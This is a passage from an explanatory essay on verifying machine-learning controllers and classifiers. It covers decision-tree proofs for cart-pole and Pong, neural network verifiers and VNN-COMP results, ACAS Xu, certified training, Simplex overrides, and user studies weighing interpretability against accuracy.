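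That proof took 6.5 minutes according to the paper's text, or 84 seconds according to its table of averages. Earlier researchers had verified the network itself by splitting the starting states into 16 parts, each of which took 10 to 59 minutes. The two groups used different tools, so the comparison shows only roughly how much time the tree saved.

For cart-pole, Schilling and colleagues proved that the three-leaf tree keeps the pole within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of upright forever. They tracked the sets of reachable states until every new set lay inside those already explored, so no new states could appear however long the system ran. The paper's text gives the 0.06 limit in degrees, but its equations use radians.

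The proof by Schilling and colleagues does not necessarily contradict the failures that König and colleagues found within 200 steps, because the two papers studied different trees and different properties. The proof covers only the pole's angle and angular velocity, so the cart could still run off the end of the track, which König and colleagues count as a failure.

Schilling and colleagues could not verify a controller that swings the pole up from a hanging position. They also proved that the general verification problem is hard even when each action only adds a fixed amount to each variable. For a limited number of steps it is PSPACE-complete, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case. For unlimited time it is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every case correctly. Proofs that cover all time, like those for toy Pong and the pole's angle, therefore need an argument suited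 to the particular system.

The controllers in these continuous-control proofs have two to six state variables, and most of the trees are small. Bastani and colleagues report no proof for their much larger half-cheetah tree. So there is less evidence about verification on the robot tasks where replacing a network with a tree can greatly reduce reward.

### Retraining on counterexamples

König and colleagues automated the kind of repair that people did by hand on the toy Pong tree. Their system traces each failure a few steps back, to states from which the controller might still recover, and starts half of the new training episodes there. It then verifies the retrained tree and repeats the process. They tested this on trees they had trained directly by reinforcement learning instead of copying from a network.

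On cart-pole, the verifier initially proved the trees safe for an average of 63.8 steps. Retraining raised this to at least 92.7, but the average reward fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. König and colleagues suggest that the reward fell because training episodes ended after 200 steps, while the reward is measured over 500. Retraining from ordinary starting states gave a lower bound of 85.2 verified steps, but kept the reward at 477, 54 points higher. The verifier did not prove any tree safe for all 200 steps, mostly because it ran out of memory.

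The results were better on a version of mountain car with continuous actions, where the property is that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps. None of the original trees met this property from every starting position. Retraining on counterexamples produced a tree that provably did so in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 of 60 when retraining on ordinary starting states. The average reward rose from 84 to 92 with both methods, so the proof didn't require a loss of performance.

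### Stability and the choice of teacher

A controller is stable if the system approaches its target from every starting state in some region around the target. Bastani and colleagues tried to prove stability for a cart-pole tree that earned the full reward of 200, but neither the tree nor the network it came from was stable. The reward only required the pole not to fall, so a policy that let it rock back and forth forever could still get a perfect score.

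They therefore needed a different teacher and chose an iterative linear quadratic regulator. This control method calculates its actions from a model of the system and is known to be stable when the dynamics are approximately linear. The new tree had one question and two leaves, each containing a linear formula for the force instead of a fixed push. This tree also earned a reward of 200, so gaining stability did not reduce the reward.

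The proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else in the region and always decreasing as the system moves. It works like height in a bowl, where a state that keeps moving downhill ends up at the bottom. In the simplest version,

V(s) = sᵀPs

where s is the list of state variables, measured from the target, and P is a table of weights for their squares and products. An optimiser looks for the largest number ρ such that V decreases at every state with V(s) ≤ ρ, apart from the target itself.

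Certifying the region took 3.9 seconds. It includes every state in which all four variables are within 0.03 of the target (about 1.7 degrees for the angle). The region is small compared with the safety proof's starting values, which went up to 0.05, but it is far larger than the one an exhaustive search certified in more than ten minutes.

The calculation uses only the formula from the leaf that contains the target. Bastani and colleagues then keep the part of the region that lies inside that leaf, but a trajectory could start there and cross into the other leaf, where a different formula applies. The argument is complete only if the whole region V(s) ≤ ρ fits inside the target's leaf.

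### A robustness calculation by hand

Robustness is how much a state can change before the policy chooses a different action. Checking it doesn't require a model of the dynamics, which is why Bastani and colleagues could do so for Atari Pong. The check is simple enough to do by hand for the three-leaf cart-pole tree.

Suppose θ is 0.03 and ω is −0.15, so the tree pushes right. The other two leaves push left. Reaching the leaf with θ ≤ −0.014 requires changing θ by 0.03 + 0.014 = 0.044, and reaching the leaf with ω ≤ −0.201 requires changing ω by 0.201 − 0.15 = 0.051. The tree will therefore push right as long as neither variable changes by as much as 0.044, the smaller of the two amounts.

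Now suppose θ is −0.02 and ω is −0.25, so the tree pushes left. Changing θ by just over 0.006 crosses the nearest threshold, but the leaf on the other side also pushes left. The state reaches the leaf that pushes right only if θ rises by more than 0.006 and ω by more than 0.049. The distance is the larger of these two changes, so the distance to a different action is 0.049.

Bastani and colleagues find the distance to each leaf with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem. The distance to the closest point is the minimum allowed change ε, but the paper prints the problem as a maximisation, which has no finite answer because a larger ε never violates the constraints. A linear program isn't necessary, because *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) gives a direct formula for the distance to a box. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) finds the answer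 in a single pass through the tree.

On Atari Pong, the calculation took under 3 seconds per state for VIPER's tree and 36 to 40 seconds for DAgger's larger one, so a smaller tree is quicker to verify as well as easier to read. For a neural network, Bastani and colleagues used Reluplex, a 2017 verifier, which took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished a fifth after an hour. Network verifiers have improved since then, so that comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

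Robustness is a fairly weak property. A Pong policy that never moves the paddle is perfectly robust, but it loses every game. Any useful policy has to change its action somewhere, so it can't be robust in every state. The distance also depends on the units. A change of 0.05 in angle may be much more serious than the same change in angular velocity, so engineers may need to rescale the variables first.

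### When one tree is not enough

If a single tree is too weak, builders can add up the outputs of many trees, but this makes some proofs much harder. According to *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023), checking robustness is fast for one tree but NP-complete for an ordinary ensemble, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The paper proposes training a restricted type of ensemble for which the check is fast.

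Tree ensembles can still be easier to verify than neural networks. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) trained ensembles to imitate neural policies on several tasks, including a logistics problem based on work at Airbus and a robot that must not drive into a wall. The ensembles performed about as well as the networks and were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify.

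The method groups states by whether statements such as "the robot is within two steps of the wall" are true of them. It then checks whether the policy can move from one group to another. If no path leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, the policy is safe. If there is such a path, it may not correspond to any real run, so the verifier splits the groups more finely and repeats the check.

In *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, Schubert and Höller (2026) instead store large sets of states as compact diagrams and calculate which states the policy can reach from them. They report that this took less time and verified more policies on the existing benchmarks. The method applies to problems whose variables are whole numbers within fixed limits, so it doesn't directly cover a system like cart-pole.

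These ensembles offer verification without much interpretability, because the action depends on the sum of all the trees' outputs.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof about a controller applies to the model of the dynamics, which may differ from the real system. The cart in the standard equations has no friction, for example, and its motor responds immediately. König and colleagues avoided the linear approximation used in the ten-step proof, and they rounded every bound outwards so that rounding errors could not invalidate a result. This makes the proof sound for the equations, but not necessarily for a real cart. Engineers can allow for some uncertainty by proving the property for a range of friction values or pole lengths, but this makes the sets of states larger and the proof harder to complete.

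The proofs also assume that the controller receives the true state. Suppose the angular velocity is zero and the pole's angle is −0.02, but a sensor reads the angle as −0.01. The three-leaf tree will push right when it should push left. If the sensor error has a known limit, the verifier can check every reading within that limit. A limit is harder to find for errors from a camera and a neural network, because they can depend on lighting or what is in view. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to find error limits that hold with a chosen probability. A guarantee that relies on such limits is also probabilistic.

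A proof also doesn't cover requirements that nobody stated. For example, a proof about only the pole doesn't show that the cart stays on the track. Reading the tree can help people notice such omissions, since someone who sees that the three-leaf tree never uses the cart's position might wonder what keeps the cart on the track.

A proof about an extracted tree doesn't apply to the network it came from. Even if the two agree in 99.9% of states, the network could fail in the remaining 0.1%. A flaw in the tree may also be absent from the network. In toy Pong, the solver found a start from which the tree loses but the network doesn't, though Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether the network had other losing starts. An organisation that verifies the tree therefore has to use the tree, rather than the network, to benefit from the proof.

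If a decision tree reproduces a neural network exactly, a proof about the tree also holds for the network. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts a neural controller into such a tree before verification. An ordinary distilled tree only approximates the network, so anyone who wants both the network's performance and a guarantee has to verify the network itself.

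## Keeping the network and making it verifiable

Builders who need a network's performance can keep the network and still try to get a guarantee. They can verify the network as it is or train it to be easier to verify. If the network is a controller, they can also train it together with a proof of stability, or let a simple verified controller override it near danger. Each method has a drawback, which may be added computing time, lower accuracy, a limit on the size of the system, or performance lost during overrides.

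### Why networks need case splits

Many networks consist largely of ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU takes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Both cases are linear, so if the case for every unit is fixed, a verifier can treat the whole network as one linear formula. But over a range of inputs, many units may fall into either case, and with n such units the verifier may have to check up to 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 units, that number has 91 digits, whereas the 769-node Pong tree has only 385 leaves to check. This is why the 2017 verifier Reluplex needed minutes for a Pong network, while the tree took seconds.

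Verifiers avoid most of these splits by first calculating the lowest and highest values that z can take for the inputs in question. If that range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the unit is stable and doesn't need a split.

Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

This equals the absolute value of x, so y is never more than 1. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates a separate range for each unit. Each unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the method puts y between 0 and 2, which doesn't prove the property. The range is too wide because the method doesn't account for both units depending on x, which prevents them from both outputting 1 at once.

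Splitting on the sign of x solves the problem. If x is positive, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1. If x is negative, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1. In both cases, y is at most 1.

Linear bounds prove that y is at most 1 without a split. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. Adding the lines for the two units cancels x and gives an upper bound of (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

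In larger networks, linear bounds also become too loose. Verifiers then use branch and bound, which splits the problem in two, calculates new bounds for each half and repeats. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) observes that the best tools seem to be converging on this approach, with graphics processors calculating the bounds.

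### What size of network is within reach

VNN-COMP is an annual contest between verifiers. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by either proving the property or finding a counterexample. The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, had these results on five of the benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
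| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 18 |

The number of parameters is clearly not the only thing that affects the success rate. The tool solved every problem for the largest network, but some of those problems allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most units stable. The transformers are tiny but contain more kinds of non-linear operation. The three benchmarks with 200 problems also exclude cases that a simple method could prove, so their success rates are lower than they would be for randomly chosen images.

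The image properties all concern small changes to a particular picture. Proofs about a whole range of situations exist only for much smaller networks. In one benchmark, the property has to hold throughout a bounded state space, and the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all of the benchmark's 12 problems.

In another benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies them. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems, proving 433 and finding counterexamples to the other 647, but the proofs cover only the classifier.

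A proof is also reliable only if the program that produced it is correct. Each of the 50 problems in one 2025 benchmark contained a planted counterexample, yet one tool reported proofs for 18 of them and another for 12. On the CIFAR-100 networks, a tool called NNV reported 190 proofs, far more than the winner. When the organisers allowed for rounding errors of up to a millionth, counterexamples contradicted 19 of those proofs.

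*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again the next year, in a contest with 13 tools and 3,618 problems. Two researchers built the runner-up in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Good verifiers may therefore become much easier to build, which makes it more important to check their proofs independently.

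### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The original design looks up its advice in tables. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), these tables take up over 2 gigabytes, too much for older avionics. An alternative design replaces them with 45 neural networks that need about 3 megabytes in total. The networks are the students in this case, since they are trained to imitate the tables.

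The networks are small because of the aircraft's hardware. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) explains that dividing the table into parts and training a small network for each part made the networks as fast as a table lookup. Each network has five inputs, 300 ReLUs in six layers, and an output score for each of five possible advisories. Their small size also made them a convenient test for verifiers.

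Researchers check ten properties of these networks. One is that a network should not choose "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the network's own aircraft. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which gives the 186 problems in the table above. The original verification took from seconds to days per problem, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. But for 47 of the problems, about a quarter, the answer was a counterexample, which means the network did not have the property.

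These properties concern single decisions, but the system must prevent collisions over a whole encounter. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters and found the early prototype unsafe even under favourable assumptions, such as perfect sensors and another aircraft that flies straight. The 2018 design paper had reported that the networks performed as well as the original table in simulation, so either the simulations missed the dangerous encounters or the table had the same problem.

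The networks may no longer be necessary. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes a way to shrink the tables using graphs of yes/no questions that store repeated parts only once. These diagrams give exactly the same advice as the tables, so they avoid the errors that a network introduces. It makes sense to check whether a problem needs a network before doing the work of verifying one.

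### Training for verifiability

If a network is too hard to verify, the builder can train a new one with verification in mind. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) is an early example. Its training method pushed many of the network's weights to zero, which alone made some previously intractable problems tractable. It also encouraged the ReLUs to be stable, which left the verifier fewer cases to split and made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. A modest change in training can save a lot of time because making just three more ReLUs stable can cut the number of combinations by a factor of eight.

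Later methods train directly on the bounds. Interval bound propagation training lets every pixel in a training image vary by up to a chosen amount ε. The bounds give the lowest score the correct class could get and the highest score each wrong class could get. Training adjusts the weights to improve this worst case.

Because the intervals are too wide, training also penalises the network for outputs that it can never produce. In the example above, the bounds allow y to reach 2, although it never exceeds 1. Training can lower the bound to 1.5 by shrinking the weights until the network computes 0.75 times the absolute value of x. The network then gives the wrong answer, even though the original network already had the property. According to *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), the error in the intervals grows exponentially with the number of layers.

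Newer methods reduce this problem by mixing two kinds of training. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

(1 − τ) × loss on an attacked image + τ × worst-case loss according to the intervals

An attacked image is one that a search program has altered, within the limit ε, to mislead the network. The attack underestimates the worst case and the intervals overestimate it, and the builder chooses τ to balance the two.

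Mao and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tuned each one carefully. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change of up to ε alters the answer. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so an ε of 2/255 lets each value change by two steps. Normal training gave an accuracy of 91.27%. The other results, in percent, were:

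| Training | ε | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images only | 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| Intervals only | 2/255 | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 |
| Attacked images only | 8/255 | 78.71 | 35.93 | about 0 |
| Intervals only | 8/255 | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |

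With MTL-IBP, the performance gap is about 12 points at 2/255 and 37 points at 8/255. In return, the builder gets a proof for 64% of the test images at 2/255 and 35% at 8/255. This is a large loss of performance for a narrow guarantee, since even the larger pixel change is hard for a person to see. Photographing the same object from a slightly different angle would usually change the pixels by much more.

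The network trained only on attacked images may be more robust at 2/255, because the attacks failed on 72% of images, compared with 68% for MTL-IBP. But a stronger attack might succeed more often, and the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The network's true robustness could therefore be anywhere from about 0% to 72%, while MTL-IBP's must be between 64.41% and 67.69%. So certified training may not make a network more robust, but it lets people know how robust the network is.

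The loss in accuracy depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, normal training gave 99.50% accuracy. One certified method reached 98.56%, and its certified accuracy was 93.95%, meaning that share of images was provably classified correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 30% of its full range.

### Training a controller together with a proof

Bastani and colleagues first extracted their cart-pole tree and then looked for a Lyapunov function V, which proves stability by always decreasing. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a neural controller and V together, so that each can adapt to the other.

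They first choose a box of states around the target. A search program looks for states in the box where V fails to fall or where the next state leaves the box. Training then adjusts the controller and V to remove these failures and to enlarge the region where the proof will apply. When training is finished, α,β-CROWN checks that every state s in the box meets at least one of these conditions:

- V(s) ≥ ρ, so the state is outside the region to be certified.
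- V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(s), and the next state is still in the box.

Here κ sets how quickly V must fall. If κ is 0.1, V drops to at most 35% of its starting value after ten steps. The verifier repeats the check with different values of ρ to find the largest certified region.

Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in the box, including places the final guarantee did not cover. They also certified only the largest region of the form V < ρ that fitted inside the box. Yang and colleagues give a simple example with two variables, each between −1 and 1, that both shrink by 10% at every step. If V is the sum of their squares, the earlier approach certifies a circle of area 3.14, while the new one certifies the whole box, a square of area 4.

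The difference was larger on harder problems. For a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, the search program kept finding failures under the earlier condition, so no region could be certified. The new condition gave a certified region larger than that of a standard linear controller. On a pendulum and a vehicle following a path, the certified regions contained those of all the earlier methods compared.

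Yang and colleagues show these regions as plots, but later work gives volumes. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports certified regions with 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from baseline methods. Volume ratios can be misleading when a system has many variables, because with six, a region only 7.3 times as wide in every direction has about 150,000 times the volume. That increase in width is still a large improvement for a controller that has to recover from disturbances.

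Another approach uses the verifier's bounds during training. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi and Li (2024) split difficult parts of the state space into smaller pieces as they train the controller. They report larger certified regions and faster verification afterwards.

The main limit is the number of variables. Verification took Yang and colleagues 33 seconds for the pendulum and 1.1 hours for the drone. It took 8.9 hours when the drone had to estimate its position from distance measurements, which raised the number of variables to eight, compared with 17 for half-cheetah. Yang and colleagues compare regions and computing times rather than rewards, so their results don't show how much performance is lost by making the controller verifiable.

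### Letting a verified controller take over

All these methods require a proof about the network itself. The Simplex architecture avoids this by adding a simple controller that takes over when necessary. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without any guarantee, a safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally used the architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical systems.

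The monitor must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. Suppose engineers have certified a region V < ρ for the safe controller, and every state in the region is safe. At each step, the monitor predicts the next state under the network's action. If that state is in the region, the monitor allows the action. Otherwise, the safe controller acts, and V falls. The system therefore never leaves the region, whatever the network does. The proof holds for a network of any size, but it requires accurate sensors and an accurate model of the system.

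Shielding is a similar idea from reinforcement learning. A shield monitors or corrects unsafe actions to enforce rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events (*Semantic Quorum Assurance*, 2026). On a grid of slippery ice, for example, a shield could block every move that might end in a hole and let the policy choose among the rest.

In the original Simplex design, the safe controller stays in charge once it has taken over, so one brief problem can leave the network unused for the rest of the run. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the network after the danger has passed. It can also retrain the network while the system is running, so that fewer interventions are needed. The paper's examples include a ground rover and an artificial pancreas.

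*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how engineers have applied a related idea to ACAS Xu. They divide the possible inputs into boxes, and a verifier checks the network's advice in each box against the original table. The aircraft carries the network and an extract from the table for use where the network fails the check. In an earlier study, the networks agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases. The extracts needed to correct the remaining cases took up 162 and 39 kilobytes, less than 0.2% of the size of the networks.

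### When an override costs less than a replacement

An override reduces performance only while the safe controller is running or during a switch between controllers. Replacing the network with a simpler controller reduces performance all the time, and the simpler controller has to do the whole task well. The safe controller can do the task badly as long as it prevents accidents.

Let N be the network's score, S the score of the simpler controller that could replace it, and B the score of the safe controller if it were in charge all the time. Let p be the share of the time that the safe controller is in charge, and c the total loss from switching. As a rough estimate:

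loss from replacing = N − S

loss from overriding = p(N − B) + c

Overriding therefore costs less if

p < (N − S − c) / (N − B)

Suppose the network scores 100, a verified tree scores 90, and a safe controller that mostly brakes scores 20. If switching between the network and the safe controller loses 2 points overall, the network with this override outscores the tree only when the override is active less than 10% of the time (8/80). The combination loses 5.2 points if the override is active 4% of the time, about half the tree's loss of 10, but 18 points if it is active 20% of the time.

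On cart-pole, a small tree can match the network, so replacing the network loses almost no performance and an override has no advantage. On Walker, however, Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 54% lower than the network. If switching controllers didn't itself reduce reward, a safe controller that earned no reward could override the network up to 54% of the time before the tree became the better choice. But somebody would first have to verify a controller that can stop a walking robot without letting it fall.

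The share p is hard to know in advance. It depends partly on the size of the certified region, because a small region forces the safe controller to take over often. It also depends on the network, which may keep returning to the edge of the region if the highest rewards are there. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) found that a Simplex system can perform much worse than the network alone, and it proposes fine-tuning the network on the safe controller's interventions. Builders therefore need to measure p and the score with the override running, because the network's score without it will be too optimistic.

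### Proof without readability

None of these methods explains how the network makes its predictions. A hospital could, for example, enforce the rule "asthma never lowers the predicted risk" on a pneumonia network without understanding how the network works. For each patient with asthma, the hospital would run the network twice, once with asthma recorded and once without, and use the higher risk. The final prediction could never be lower than the prediction for the same patient without asthma.

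The hospital could also check whether the network already obeys the rule. This means comparing two runs of the same network. Ladner and colleagues explain that the standard format for verification problems could not express such comparisons directly until this year's version. The 2026 contest included a benchmark that checks whether ACAS Xu networks respond to a change in the expected direction.

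Neither method would reveal a pattern that nobody had thought to look for, such as the one for chest pain.

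## Deciding whether the gain is worth the loss

A builder can measure how much performance a simpler model loses, but the benefit is harder to estimate because it depends on what people do with a model they can read. Reading a rule exposed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia project, but one success doesn't show how often reading helps. Researchers have therefore run experiments in which some people can see how a model works and others can't.

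### Noticing a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some saw its coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others, but both versions predicted the same price for nearly every apartment.

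In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then estimated prices for twelve more. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the participants.

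The last two apartments tested whether people could correct a bad prediction. One had three bathrooms but only one bedroom, and the model overpriced it because its coefficient for bathrooms was large. People who could see that coefficient stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in the second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices scaled down to typical US levels.

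The other two experiments suggest an explanation. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with the clear model then corrected its mistakes about as well as the others. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The clear model was a disadvantage without the warning but made no significant difference with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd apartment. They suggest asking users for their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases, and showing the model's workings only on request.

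The researchers' own use of the visible coefficients weakens the case these results seem to make against readable models. They could easily see that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, and they designed the unusual apartments to exploit this. Reading the model helped people who examined it in advance, even though it hindered those pricing one apartment after another. The pneumonia team also examined its models in advance. A hospital should therefore probably expect more benefit from having specialists inspect a model before approval than from showing its coefficients to a busy doctor.

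### Understanding what a model does

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people understand interpretable models better than black boxes. In one study, 168 people who worked in education saw models that predict which students will fail. In another, 168 people who worked in real estate saw models that predict which houses are worth at least $645,000. Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a linear regression or a decision tree, and one black box, a random forest with or without SHAP (a post-hoc method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction).

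Bell and colleagues asked participants to predict a model's output for one case and name the feature that mattered most to the model overall. The researchers found no significant difference between black boxes and interpretable models on either task, and participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Many participants who saw a decision tree picked the feature in its first question or in one of its last, although the instructions had told them which features were most important.

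This is weaker evidence against interpretable models than it first appears. Participants with a black box also received a list of the most important features, so they could answer the second question without understanding how the model worked. The first task may have been easy because the model's outputs were predictable. A teacher can guess that a model will flag a student who has already failed several classes without seeing inside it. A better test would use a model that does something unexpected, like the pneumonia model. A doctor who guessed its outputs from medical knowledge would have been wrong about the asthmatics.

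Bell and colleagues also found that the performance gap depended on which score they used. On the housing data, the best black box was 89% accurate and the best interpretable model 88%. But the imagined tax inspectors could visit only a quarter of the houses, so the share of correct predictions among the highest-ranked houses mattered more. On that score, the best black box reached 85% and the best interpretable model 78%. If the inspectors visited 5,400 houses, using the black box would lead them to about 380 more of the right ones. The random forest in the user study also scored only 78%, so participants did not see the black box that outperformed the interpretable models.

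In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) tested whether people benefit from a readable model adapted to them. They trained 92 GAMs that predicted demand for rental bicycles about equally well but differed in their features, number of pair terms and level of detail. In an experiment with 108 people, an algorithm learned from one group's responses which GAM to show each person. People in that group ended up with different GAMs, but they did not draw significantly better insights than the control group. Both groups reported understanding their models well. Since everyone saw a readable model, the experiment can't show whether a black box would have been worse.

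In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz warn against applying such studies directly to real decisions. Participants are usually not experts, have little incentive to do well and have never used the model before. A doctor who has worked with the same GAM for a year may no longer find its curves overwhelming. Grote and Buchholz would therefore like studies that follow users over time. They add that if several meta-analyses of realistic studies found no practical benefit from interpretability, there would be no reason to give up accuracy for it.

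### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even a careful reader can draw the wrong conclusion from a GAM, because another equally accurate GAM may have different curves. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared several algorithms for training GAMs on ten datasets. One dataset records whether 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, reoffended. Three GAMs had similar accuracy on it, but one showed no effect of race on the predicted risk and another showed a strong effect. Similarly, length of stay made no difference in one GAM and raised the predicted risk steeply in another.

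The GAM that showed no effect of race was a sparse version of the EBM. Each training step updates the feature that reduces the error most, so the model tends to rely on a few strong features. If one of these, such as zip code, is correlated with race, the model can learn a racial pattern through it and leave the race curve flat. Someone who checked only the race curve would wrongly conclude that the model was free of racial bias.

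Sparse GAMs can also be less accurate for small groups. Chang and colleagues measured this with cross-entropy loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened. On the Florida data, the sparse EBM's loss was 0.5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall, but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. There were only 31 of them, so this could be chance. On a larger census dataset, where the models predicted income, the sparse EBM's loss was 5.3% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other".

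Some algorithms also hide data errors that others reveal. In one set of intensive-care records, many healthier patients had no measurement of how well their lungs passed oxygen to the blood, and somebody had filled the gaps with the average value, 332. The EBM's curve drops sharply at 332, which would make a careful reader suspicious. A GAM built from smooth curves can't drop that sharply, so it hid the problem and underestimated the risk for patients with nearby values.

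Rudin uses the Rashomon effect to argue that a good simple model probably exists. The same effect means readers shouldn't put too much trust in any one model's curves. A hospital could train GAMs with two or three algorithms and have specialists look closely wherever the curves differ.

### What people affected by the decisions prefer

Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two citizens' juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population, who spent five days hearing experts and discussing the question. For each of four uses of AI, they voted for one of three systems. One gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert. Another gave a partial explanation and matched the expert. The last gave no explanation but was more accurate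 than the expert. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

| Use | Full explanation, lowest accuracy | Partial explanation, middle accuracy | No explanation, highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors thought that a patient mainly needs a correct diagnosis or a suitable kidney. They saw more use for explanations in recruitment and criminal justice, where a rejected job applicant or an offender might learn from one. They also worried more about biased data in those areas, and nobody raised this concern about stroke diagnosis. The asthma pattern suggests that the jurors may have trusted hospital data too much.

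The difference between the medical and other uses may be partly due to the witnesses. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker from a stroke charity, while the witnesses for the other uses were people who might operate the systems. Van der Veer and colleagues also chose the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, so the votes don't show how jurors would decide if the gap were a realistic one or two points.

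Professionals may have different preferences. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians by Diprose and colleagues, in which 88% preferred explainable AI. But the physicians didn't have to give up any accuracy for it, and they might have answered differently if they had.

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people from the US and the UK. When accuracy was not at stake, people rated interpretability as important, especially for decisions with serious consequences or about scarce resources. In one study, 261 people considered models with accuracies from 60% to 90%, and the average rating of interpretability stayed above "moderately important" at every level.

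In two other studies, with 112 and 1,344 people, participants chose a position on a slider between a completely accurate AI that nobody could explain and a completely explainable AI with no accuracy. On average, they leaned towards accuracy, and more strongly when the stakes were high, though the stakes made very little difference in the larger study. The published test results imply that the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so a large share of the answers probably favoured explanation. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of accuracy emphasised mistakes, which may have made accuracy more attractive.

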